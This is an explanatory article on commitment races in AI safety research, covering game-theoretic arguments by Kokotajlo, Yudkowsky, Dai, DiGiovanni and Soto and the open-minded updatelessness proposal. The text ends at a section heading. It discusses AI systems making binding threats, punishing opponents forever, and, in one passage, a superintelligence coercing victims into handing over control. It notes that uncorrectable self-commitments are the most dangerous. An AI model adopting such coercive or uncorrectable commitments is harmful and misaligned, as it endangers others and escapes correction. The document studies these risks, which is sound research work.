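# Commitment races and open-minded updatelessness in conflict between AI systems

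## Why rational agents might race to commit

A commitment race is a situation in which each of two agents gains by committing before it learns about the other's commitments. An agent commits when it binds its future behaviour in a way it cannot undo, even if the result is bad. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI safety researchers took it up because software may be able to bind itself far more tightly than a person or a government can. They worry that two capable AI systems, each reasoning sensibly from its own position, could commit to incompatible demands and then be unable to escape a fight that neither wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

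### Chicken and the steering wheel

The simplest setting is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Each wants to dare while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The payoffs come from Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, which analyse a crisis between two states with the same ranking of outcomes. Driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

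| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 dares** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Each driver does best to swerve if the other dares and to dare if the other swerves. There are therefore two outcomes in which neither driver would gain by switching alone, one favouring each driver, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them. Drivers who cannot coordinate may end up randomising. If each dares one time in five, neither can do better by changing the odds, and they crash 4 per cent of the time, with an average payoff of −0.2 each.

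Now suppose driver 2 throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of driver 1. Collins uses this example in *Strategic moves and commitment* to show how a game changes when one player removes an option. Driver 1 can now either swerve and get −1 or crash and get −5, so driver 1 swerves and driver 2 gets 1. In Slantchev's version, a state burns the bridge behind it and raises its payoff from an expected −0.2 to a certain 1 just by making itself unable to back down. The restriction has to be observable and irreversible. Throwing out the wheel doesn't commit driver 2 if there is a spare in the car, and it doesn't deter driver 1 if driver 1 doesn't see it.

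Much of this goes back to *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980). Schelling imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling then imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Bargaining there comes down to making the first firm offer. But if the two parties are in different towns and bargain by letter, with each letter binding its writer once signed, the buyer may sign at $16,000 while the seller's letter at $19,000 is already in the post. The sale then fails, although both would have preferred a price in between.

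Schelling also saw that ignorance can help a bargainer. If everyone knows he cannot be reached, the other side cannot use news of its own commitment to deter him from making one. A blindfold helps a driver in a game of chicken in the same way, because there is little point in throwing away a steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it. But a blindfolded driver has to guess what the other will do, and two blindfolded drivers can easily crash.

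A driver who doesn't know what the other has done takes a risk either way, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. If the other driver is "crazy" and will not swerve, throwing out the wheel means a crash, but doing nothing invites the other driver to throw out theirs. Slantchev's payoffs allow a rough calculation. Assume, for illustration, that an uncommitted driver always swerves for a committed one, and that when neither has committed, each dares one time in five. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver has already committed.

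- Throwing out the wheel is worth (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−5) = 1 − 6*c*.
- Keeping it is worth *c* × (−1) + (1 − *c*) × (−0.2) = −0.2 − 0.8*c*.

Throwing out the wheel is the better choice whenever *c* is below about 0.23. If the other driver would use any delay to commit, keeping the wheel is worth only −1, and the threshold rises to a third. Two drivers who each put *c* at 10 per cent will therefore both throw out their wheels, each expecting a payoff of 0.4, and both will get −5. Choices that were good *ex ante*, given what each driver knew at the time, turned out to be terrible *ex post*.

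### Commitment without a steering wheel

An agent can also bind itself through the way it makes decisions. The usual illustration is a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A perfectly honest party, able to predict your choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. On tails it pays you $1,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid the $100 on heads. (Nesov's original has a prize of $10,000 and the two sides of the coin the other way round.)

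Someone who decides after seeing heads will keep the money, since paying gains nothing. Before the toss, the same person would gladly sign a contract to pay. A half chance of losing $100 and a half chance of gaining $1,000 is worth $450 in expectation, while a person who is going to refuse can expect zero. Without the contract, a person who sees heads will abandon the plan that looked best before the toss.

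An agent that falls into this pattern is updateful, meaning it takes in the evidence and does whatever now looks best. An updateless agent pays even though it knows the coin came up heads, because it follows the policy that looked best under its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it took in the evidence. Under that prior, heads and tails were equally likely, and the policy of paying had an expected value of $450.

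A driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken makes one commitment about one encounter, while an agent that becomes updateless settles at once what it will do in every situation its prior covers, including which demands it will refuse, which threats it will carry out, and whom it will pay. *The Commitment Races problem* therefore treats going updateless as equivalent to making many commitments at once. How good those commitments are depends on the agent's prior at that moment. If the agent starts out expecting most opponents to give in, the best policy from that prior may be to dare in every game of Chicken, and the agent will keep daring even after it meets an opponent who has no steering wheel.

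The same puzzle arises if the payment depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, instead of on a coin. Until you work out the digit, both possibilities are equally likely to you, and a promise to pay is again worth $450. If you work it out and let your choice depend on the answer, you lose that value. Thinking can therefore leave an agent worse off, just as looking at the coin can. No real agent has worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so one that plans to become updateless must decide how long to think first. More thinking leads to a wiser policy, but it also reveals what other agents are likely to do, and an agent that learns this before fixing its policy will tend to adapt to them.

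### Why consequentialists race

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than moral philosophers usually do. These agents consider only the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the present situation came about, even if somebody deliberately made their options bad. Kokotajlo admitted that the definition was somewhat fuzzy, but it distinguishes these agents from a person who refuses a demand because it is blackmail.

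Consequentialists of this kind are, in his words, both "bullies" and "cowards", because they choose every action by its consequences. They make threats when the victim might give in and will not retaliate, since they expect to benefit. They also give in to credible threats, since once a threat is in place, resisting would leave them worse off.

In ordinary life, reputation gives people a reason to resist threats. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so even a consequentialist child may refuse. But the stakes of a single encounter can be high enough, or its effects on reputation weak enough, that concern for future encounters no longer outweighs the immediate harm of refusing. Among consequentialists, the agent that commits first then gains a great deal. It can win at Chicken, extract concessions by threat, or take most of a resource that two agents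 have to divide. A potential victim can protect itself by committing never to give in, but only if it does so before the threat is made, so it also has a reason to commit quickly.

Kokotajlo adds that repeated dealings do not always remove the advantage, and cites the folk theorem. This is a family of results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable in repeated games if the players punish departures from them. If both players initially expect player 1 to punish any departure from player 1's favourite arrangement, that arrangement can last indefinitely. Player 1 can create that expectation by making an early, credible commitment. The theorem shows only that repetition does not rule out a lopsided result, not that the earlier agent wins.

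In this argument, which agent commits first depends on what each knew when it chose, and has little to do with clock time. Each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own timeline, and it comes second if it has already learned of another agent's commitment when it chooses. Suppose system A starts running on Monday and spends the week studying the code of system B, which will be switched on that Friday. If the code shows that B will dare whatever happens, A swerves. B has then committed first, even though A started running earlier.

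So thinking can make an agent lose the advantage of committing first. An agent can learn an opponent's commitments by simulating it in detail, or less exactly by reflecting for a few minutes on the incentives both sides face. A consequentialist adapts to what it learns, and an opponent that foresees this can exploit it. The agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much, when it is least able to tell a good commitment from a bad one.

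Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money and end the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would rather take the money one turn before the other does. Reasoning backward from the last turn, the first player therefore takes the money on the first move. Consequentialist agents would likewise gain as a group from learning more about the world and one another before they commit, but each gains by committing early.

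He thought the pressure to commit would be worst in acausal bargaining, where agents that never communicate reach terms by predicting each other's reasoning. Many other agents may then be observing an agent's thoughts and acting on them. The agent cannot bluff, and the longer it thinks, the greater the chance that it learns of another agent's commitment before making its own. He left open whether this kind of bargaining ever happens, and the question remains unresolved. But the basic argument requires only that agents can learn about each other and bind themselves.

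Parts of the argument date back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which imagines people who cannot hide their dispositions and never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out threats even at a loss. A threat-fulfiller could demand the largest share of every joint venture, or enslave the others by threatening mutual destruction. The others could protect themselves by becoming equally transparent "threat-ignorers", whom no threat-fulfiller would bother to threaten. In Parfit's example, a slave-master with a bomb briefly forgets that his slave has become a threat-ignorer and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master blows them both up. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore the threat while knowing about the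 bomb. An updateless agent rejects that distinction and follows the policy even then.

According to Kokotajlo, people interested in decision theory began discussing the problem online around 2009. He credited Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with having already described the version that arises from acausal bargaining.

### Two ideas of fairness

A commitment race can end badly even if neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and commitment races, and each then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One AI defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard mathematical account of fair division. Many years later the AIs meet, learn about each other, and find themselves locked into all-out war.

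For example, suppose the two agents can agree to any non-negative payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ for which *u*₂ is at most 10 and at most 20 − 2*u*₁. Without a deal, both get zero.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two payoffs. Along the sloping edge of the possible deals, the product is *u*₁(20 − 2*u*₁), which peaks at *u*₁ = 5, so the solution is (5, 10). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get in any deal, which is 10 for both. That requires *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 20 − 2*u*₁, so the solution is about (6.67, 6.67).

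If agent 1 insists on 6.67, agent 2 can get at most 6.67, and if agent 2 insists on 10, agent 1 can get at most 5. No deal satisfies both, and each agent is a bully by the other's standard. Without a deal, agent 1 forgoes the 5 it could have had by yielding, and agent 2 forgoes 6.67. Both have also committed to punish, so the final result is worse than zero.

The two solutions disagree because of the rule that *u*₂ cannot exceed 10. Without it, both give (5, 10). The cap removes only deals that neither solution would have selected, so the Nash solution stays the same. But it also halves the most that agent 2 could get, from 20 to 10, which shifts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in agent 1's favour. The solutions therefore differ on whether losing options that nobody was going to use should count against agent 2. Thoughtful people can disagree about that, and two AIs that settled it early and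 separately might well disagree too.

Whether these two rules clash depends on which agent uses which. If agent 1 uses the Nash solution and agent 2 uses Kalai-Smorodinsky, they demand 5 and 6.67, and both demands can be met with some value left over. If each agent picked its rule by tossing a coin, they would have a one in four chance of conflict, whereas they are certain to conflict if each picks the rule that favours itself.

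### Objections, and why AI systems may be more exposed

Kokotajlo argued that a commitment race makes even intelligent agents stupid at the moment they commit. He was answering the objection that an intelligent agent would see the war coming and choose a better commitment, one that leaves room for other reasonable ideas of fairness. An agent has a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but it also has a motive to commit while it can still influence others, which leads it to decide earlier, when it knows less. Even an AI wiser than its makers might make mistakes they have not anticipated.

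The reply shows that agents face pressure to commit, but not how strong that pressure is. In the calculation with the two drivers, a driver no longer has a reason to commit blind once they think it fairly likely that the other has already done so. A race therefore requires agents who believe that most of the others would still give way. The reply also assumes that commitments are permanent. Later work examines whether an agent could keep the right to revise one.

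Another objection is that threats, submission and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, so there is no reason to expect worse behavior from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Kokotajlo replied that AGI may lack several of the things that protect people.

AI systems may find it easier than people to make binding commitments. Few people can commit at will to lifelong revenge, but an AI that can edit its own code may be able to adopt "grim trigger", the strategy of punishing a single offence forever. An AI's commitments should also be easier to make credible, particularly if other agents can inspect or predict its reasoning. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human bully, which makes threats less risky for them. Reputation may also restrain them less, partly because a sufficiently devastating threat outweighs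 any concern for later encounters, and partly because an AI may not believe that there are other powerful agents around who would exploit a show of weakness.

Older work on deterrence both supports and qualifies the point about code. Slantchev describes fully automatic retaliation as perfectly credible and extremely dangerous. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a stray satellite, and if no human can intervene, the mistake leads to disaster. Schelling noticed that the seller in the house-buyer's bet can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A commitment in software has the same weakness while a developer or operator can rewrite it, because the other side can bargain with that person instead. Kokotajlo's first reason therefore applies most strongly to systems that no one can correct.

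He also pointed out that people do make brutal threats and get into ruinous fights, especially where no authority can stop them. AGI would need to avoid these outcomes more reliably than people have.

The last objection in the post is that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for every other argument of the form "act now, before it is too late", and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped so but would not count on it. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a system could be competent at almost everything and still reason like the two drivers with their 10 per cent estimates. A salesman's false deadline works only on someone who has misjudged the facts, whereas the drivers' arithmetic was correct.

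Kokotajlo's post opens with the label "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and it offers an argument with examples but no formal model or experiment. He did not present disastrous commitments as the default outcome, and he ended by saying he was not certain the problem was a big one. He was concerned because the stakes were so large. He would not have been surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than value alignment, the problem of getting an AI to share human values. His reason was that an AI that shared our values and then fought everyone else over them might leave us worse off than one that cared only about making paperclips. In notes he added later, he wrote that the post had stood the test of time and that, as of September 2020, he thought the problem was one of the most important things to think about, though he also became more hopeful about how very capable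 agents would handle it.

His own experience had made him wary of making binding commitments early. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. By the time he wrote the post, he was glad he had had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

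## Would more capable agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his work on decision theory, thinks sensible agents would not race. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, he argued that races occur only between agents who "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. In a game of Chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only because the other driver will swerve, so a driver gains much less from committing early if the other might not.

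### Giving in with a chosen probability

In Yudkowsky's example, two players can divide $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. He considers $5 each fair. One player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if it gets less. If the second player always takes the best available option, it accepts the remaining $4, and would accept $1 if the demand were $9. Yudkowsky would instead have the second player accept the $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for the fair share.

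In general, a responder facing a demand for *x* dollars, where *x* is more than 5, gives in with a probability below 5/*x*, so the demander's expected gain is always below $5. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because that probability depends on the demand's size, not its timing.

The policy is meant to discourage unfair demands, but a responder that receives one anyway loses money by following the policy, since it gets nothing if it refuses and 10 − *x* if it gives in.

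| Demand | Chance of giving in (just under) | Demander expects (just under) | Responder expects (just under) | Responder gets by always giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

A responder facing a demand for $6 gives up about 67 cents in expectation compared with accepting. This loss is largest, at about 86 cents, when the demand is close to $7. The demander loses almost nothing compared with asking for $5, so the responder bears nearly all the cost of the failed deals.

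A responder who always refused unfair demands would deter them more strongly, but would also lose every deal with someone who sincerely had a different idea of fairness. In the example of the two AIs that disagreed over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, agent 1 wanted 6.67, and agent 2 thought agent 1's fair share was 5. If agent 2 used Yudkowsky's policy, it would accept agent 1's demand just under three times in four. When it refused, both would get nothing, but neither would then punish the other. Yudkowsky stressed that he is not "locked into warfare" with agents that demand $6, and that he doesn't look for ways to threaten them in return.

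Yudkowsky's confidence that something like this works in general comes from earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents would have to betray each other if each knew the other was perfectly rational, and he developed timeless decision theory while looking for an alternative. He recommends being equally suspicious of any argument that the first agent to commit gets $9, especially if it implies that the less capable agent should win.

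### The agents that people actually build

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. Someone who turns down a sure $4 because the demand was unfair is not a consequentialist in his narrow sense, so his original argument doesn't cover that policy. He thought agents who deserved to be called rational would probably handle these situations safely, but he was less sure that the first powerful AIs would be such agents.

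He pointed out that an expert asked today for an account of rational choice will probably offer a standard decision theory or the game-theoretic advice to choose a best response to one's opponent. All of these are consequentialist in his sense. Developers might build an AI that way on purpose, or the AI might absorb such ideas from its surroundings while it was still immature. Training might also reinforce narrow consequentialism, because it works well when an agent is acting alone. By the time the AI could change how it makes decisions, it might already be thinking about commitment races and be caught up in one.

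Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone had worked out even the theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck in the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it plausible that the real solution would look like everyone trying to win the race as cleverly as they could, or a messy mix of racing and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties a solution should have, and did not claim he could derive one.

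The pie example illustrates Dai's doubt. The policy needs a fair share to start from, and $5 is an obvious choice when two players in identical positions divide $10, but most disputes have no such obvious midpoint.

### Whom the policy deters

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, raised a different objection in 2023. A policy of resisting unfair demands deters only demanders who consider it before choosing their demand. Yudkowsky's responder refuses to adapt to the demander, because adapting would let the demander exploit it. A demander can refuse to adapt for the same reason. It may have committed to demanding $9 earlier, expecting a more compliant responder, and by the time it meets Yudkowsky's responder, it is too late for either to change course.

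Such a demander needn't be stupid. Suppose it thinks that one responder in ten always gives in, that the rest follow Yudkowsky's policy, and that everyone accepts a demand for $5. A demand for $9 is then worth about 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = $5.40, which is more than the fair demand would get. Because the policy holds the demander to just under $5, even a small chance of meeting a responder who always gives in makes the higher demand worthwhile. To deter this demander, the responders who follow the policy would have to accept a demand for $9 only about half the time, instead of 56 per cent. If the demander thought that more than five responders in nine always gave in, it would gain by demanding $9 even if all the others refused every time.

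Inspecting each other's code does not guarantee that AIs will avoid the race either. An AI has a reason to ask for less if it sees that the other is firmly committed to refusing high demands, but it has just as good a reason to give in if it sees a firm commitment to a high demand. Each would like the other to adapt.

Martín Soto, who has also worked on updatelessness, extended the point in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Suppose the other player thinks its fair share is more than $5. It could check whether you use Yudkowsky's policy with $5 as the fair share, and punish you according to how far your figure is from its own. You would then have a reason to adopt its figure, just as your policy gives it a reason to adopt yours.

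Yudkowsky denied that capable agents would compete over who could reason at the higher level. He would refuse offers from an opponent who tried, and no extra sophistication on its part would change his behaviour. Soto accepted that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could act this way, but asked why most of them would. Refusing still costs the responder the $1 it was offered. The principle that nobody should profit from out-reasoning others is a view about fairness that a different mind might not share. A young superintelligence would have good reason to be stubborn if it believed most others were simulating it and adapting to what they saw.

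The dispute therefore depends largely on whether capable agents will come to reason about bargaining in the same way. DiGiovanni accepts that they should converge on many problems, because some methods work better than others. But which bargaining methods work depends on whom an agent meets. An AI that has mostly dealt with opponents who give in easily will learn different lessons from one that has mostly dealt with firm opponents. Even two AIs with the same decision theory may model a dispute differently or notice different evidence about each other. An AI may also face a high-stakes bargain long before its reasoning is as good as it could be.

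He also questioned the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, and two programs that can read each other's code can each commit to cooperate if the other does. When they divide a pie, many deals are better for both than a fight, but each side prefers a different one, and better technology for making agreements does not settle which deal they should choose.

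DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because they are compatible with a wider range of opponents. But he objects to treating this outcome as guaranteed, since some AIs may care so little about the losses from a fight that they would rather gamble on greedy demands.

### Learning without losing bargaining power

Soto argued in 2024 that updateless superintelligences would still face a trade-off between learning and keeping their bargaining power, although some people expect updatelessness to let them avoid these problems. An agent that adapts to its opponent in Chicken never crashes, but an opponent that knows this will dare every time.

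Soto argued that an agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can still exploit the dependence. Otherwise, the agent is ignoring what it learned, which makes it updateless.

An agent could escape the trade-off if it knew exactly when each fact would help and when it would hurt. For example, if it knew that the trillionth digit of pi would be useful only for answering a quiz question, it could commit to working out the digit for the quiz and then forgetting it, so the digit wouldn't affect its other choices. Real agents rarely know this much about the situations they will face. There are countless policies between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and in his work with Abram Demski, Soto found no general rule for choosing among them.

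Yudkowsky disagreed with this picture of updatelessness. He said an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact in the way its past self would have wanted. The exception is when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something, and he said the punishing agent should lose by doing so.

Another participant in the discussion explained why such an agent might refuse to swerve even after learning that its opponent has committed to dare. The agent could be a simulation that the opponent is running to decide whether to commit. If the simulated agent chooses to crash rather than swerve, the opponent may decide not to commit, and the real agent then never faces the threat.

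This is a good reason not to fear information, but the agent's policy may still be bad. If the opponent really has committed, an agent that is willing to crash will crash. Whether the policy is worth that risk depends on how likely each case is under the agent's prior, and a prior fixed early may be badly wrong. Soto replied that making every piece of information harmless would require complete updatelessness, and that the world is too complicated for anyone to settle on a prior once and for all. Two updateless agents can also clash because they start from different priors.

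It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Soto compared a fully updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on one estimate of the odds. Gamblers who risk only part of their money tend to survive longer, and agents that keep learning might similarly outlast those that don't. But they might also lose most of their resources to opponents that exploit their flexibility.

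Soto did not think anyone could be more than 80 per cent confident that most superintelligences would converge on the same well-defined level of updatelessness, and his own estimate was below 50 per cent. He took the same view of the claim that they would easily coordinate on efficient deals without falling into commitment races. These are personal estimates that do not come from a model or data set, but he made them after working directly on the problem.

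### Refusing to look

An agent might also protect itself by refusing to learn what others have committed to. One reader of *The Commitment Races problem* objected that this makes any commitment useless, as when a driver in a game of Chicken wears a blindfold. The reader suggested that two blindfolded drivers could each carry a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, to avoid crashing blind. They would then be playing ordinary Chicken, but neither would have a reason to remove the steering wheel, because the other couldn't see it.

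Kokotajlo replied that the race would continue over which equipment to have. A driver with a scanner can react to the other car, so a driver known to have only a blindfold may make the driver with the scanner swerve. The reader answered that going without a scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it, which again requires communication.

Kokotajlo added that when agents learn about each other by simulation, refusing to look at your opponent doesn't stop your opponent from looking at you. Refusing to look is also a commitment, because it binds you to act on your prior and relies on others to notice and adapt.

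*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposes a full solution in which artificial superintelligences (ASIs) deliberately avoid learning each other's commitments before making their own. According to the post, the agents are under no real time pressure. They only have to finish their commitments before they look at anyone else's, and before their own reasoning takes so much computation to simulate that nobody can read the result. Each agent can therefore think carefully about what others are likely to regard as fair.

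In the post's example, two agents commit to shares of a pie without looking at each other's choice. If each asks for 49 per cent, both get it. If each asks for 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends with share *s*, then *s* = 49 − ½(51 − *s*), which gives *s* = 47. Because their demands overlap, they lose 6 per cent of the pie between them, which is much better than a war.

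The extra penalty is meant to make greedy demands risky. If each agent only cut the other back to 49 per cent, a greedy agent could ask for 70 per cent. It would get 70 per cent from anyone who asked for just 30, and would still keep 49 per cent against everyone else, so it would lose nothing by asking. Yudkowsky's policy has a similar weakness if the responder sets its chance of giving in only slightly below 5/*x*.

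The author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author conceded that an agent might, before it had finished committing, accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by it, and gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. On 16 April the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw concerns opponents that have made themselves like a rock with an ultimatum attached, so that nobody can negotiate with them. An agent could add an exception to its commitment to give in to any such opponent that became a rock before learning of the exception. This would save the agent from some fights, and it would not seem to encourage more ultimatums, because it rewards only opponents that did not know about it. But if agents make this exception, becoming a rock in ignorance of it may be a winning strategy after all, and the race can start again.

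Kokotajlo described a similar danger in reply to a reader who favoured conditional commitments. While working out which exceptions to include, an agent may realise that a certain opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and give in by writing an exception for that opponent. The April post still expressed hope that the pie scheme could keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. That would limit the damage from a race but not prevent one.

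### Why Kokotajlo became more hopeful

Kokotajlo later came to think that capable agents would probably cope better than people do, although he kept the problem among his top priorities. He accepted Dai's point that perhaps no simple decision theory handles commitment races well, but an agent need not follow one. A wise and virtuous human with good tools and time to think might outperform all the standard theories, and an AI could reason more like that person.

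He argued that real agents do not start out as consequentialists in his sense unless someone builds them that way. Evolution and culture have given people defences against exploitation, such as anger and a sense of fairness, and AIs may acquire defences of their own. An AI might check each possible action against a learned sense of what counts as being exploited, and revise that sense as its moral reasoning improves. An opponent could look for loopholes, but the AI could learn to treat that search as exploitation too. The more agents have such defences, the less a bully gains, because it gets into damaging fights and the others may gang up on it.

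An AI could study history to learn which ways of dealing with others worked when strangers met. Some cultures have let people bind themselves with oaths, and those who broke them lost status. Many have developed ideas of fairness that work between people with different interests. The AI could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good bargaining strategy, while continuing to learn about everything else. This would reduce the risk of learning about a threat too early, provided the AI could keep the subjects apart.

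DiGiovanni doubted that a built-in refusal to be exploited would be enough, because exploiters might, for the same reason, adopt an equally firm rule against compromise. Kokotajlo answered that an agent who never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them, since the exploiter gains nothing, but he agreed that the agent could still be badly hurt. Both expected that agents would fairly rarely commit to harming others in ways that also harm themselves, but neither was confident enough to dismiss the problem.

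Dai was less impressed by the human record because many people give in to empty threats and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. He argued that AIs that learned from people or deferred to them might do no better, and could do worse when they faced threats unlike any in human history. Kokotajlo replied that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it.

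Dai thought the comparison was too comforting, because human exploiters need their victims alive and not desperate enough to rebel, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that deferred to people would handle threats about as well as those people do. He thought that if AGI did lead to a really nasty conflict, this would be one of the most likely causes, along with people building naive consequentialists and releasing them.

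## Open-minded updatelessness: revising a commitment after thinking of something new

An agent that commits early may misjudge the odds or fail to consider something important. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin of the Center on Long-Term Risk addressed the second problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worried that a commitment race would push early AGI systems to become updateless before they had thought of everything relevant, such as the ideas of fairness another system might hold. They proposed that an agent should stay updateless but rebuild its prior and reconsider its commitments whenever it conceives of a new possibility.

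### Why a new possibility is different from new evidence

A card player who is unsure whether an opponent holds an ace has both possibilities in mind and can give each a probability, but someone who has never heard of a crucial rule in a board game can't give it one. Their awareness grows if they discover the rule halfway through the game.

Conditioning, the standard way of learning from evidence, cannot handle a possibility the agent has only just thought of. It removes the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest until they add up to 1 again. Suppose an agent has thought only of X and Y, and gives them 70 and 30 per cent. If it then thinks of Z, which is incompatible with both, conditioning keeps it certain that either X or Y is true. Z gets zero probability, which later evidence cannot raise, because scaling up zero still gives zero. The agent needs a new prior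 to give Z a probability above zero.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. Its behaviour stays consistent over time, but it never corrects for what it failed to consider. Its plan may even stop making sense, for example if the newly discovered rule forbids the next move.

An open-minded updateless agent works out what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. The agent remains updateless because it doesn't condition on the evidence it has seen.

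### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice sees its move before making her own, but the predictor has already predicted how she will respond to each move it could make. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

A normal predictor chooses its best response to Alice's policy. If her policy is to swerve when it dares, it dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever it does, it swerves and she gets 0. So Alice should always dare if she is sure the predictor is normal.

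A "crazy" predictor dares no matter what Alice's policy is. It may still be rational, since it might enjoy crashing or might have committed to daring because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. Let *p* be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected payoff | If *p* = 0.05 | If *p* = 0.5 |
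|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should plan to swerve if *p* is more than 10 per cent. If *p* is 5 per cent she does better by always daring, and if it is 50 per cent she does much better by swerving.

An updateful Alice would swerve at any value of *p* once she saw the predictor dare, because swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. An updateless Alice with *p* at 5 per cent would still dare. She can infer that this predictor is crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so she knows she will crash. She accepts the crash because the same policy gets her 0 in the other 95 per cent of cases.

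### How a normal predictor can exploit her

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. If it dares instead, something she considered impossible has happened, and she thinks of crazy predictors for the first time.

A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have thought crazy predictors were at the start. If she splits her prior evenly between the two types she can now think of, *p* is 0.5, and she swerves.

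But a normal predictor can foresee this too, so it dares, expecting that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She gets −1, although the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this way if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have.

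Open-mindedness has two versions. An *ex-ante optimal* agent always follows the best policy according to its rebuilt prior. An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew.

In this game, Alice can avoid exploitation only by always daring, which she now values at −5, whereas she values swerving at −1. She cannot both avoid exploitation and choose the policy she now prefers, because always daring protects her from a normal predictor but makes her crash into a crazy one. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can reveal something that leads an agent to change its policy in the adversary's favour, if the change hurts the agent against that adversary but helps it on average.

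Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version, and think the unexploitable one puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. With *p* at 0.5, swerving leaves Alice 1 worse off in the half of cases where the predictor is normal, and 9 better off in the other half. If she believes her rebuilt prior, refusing to be exploited means knowingly choosing the worse policy. The case for swerving is much less clear-cut near the threshold. With *p* at 0.11, her expected payoff is −1 if she swerves and −1.1 if she dares. She therefore gains only 0.1 on average by adopting a policy that 89 per cent of her opponents will exploit, and a small error in the prior would make daring the better choice.

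### Racing to shape what others think of

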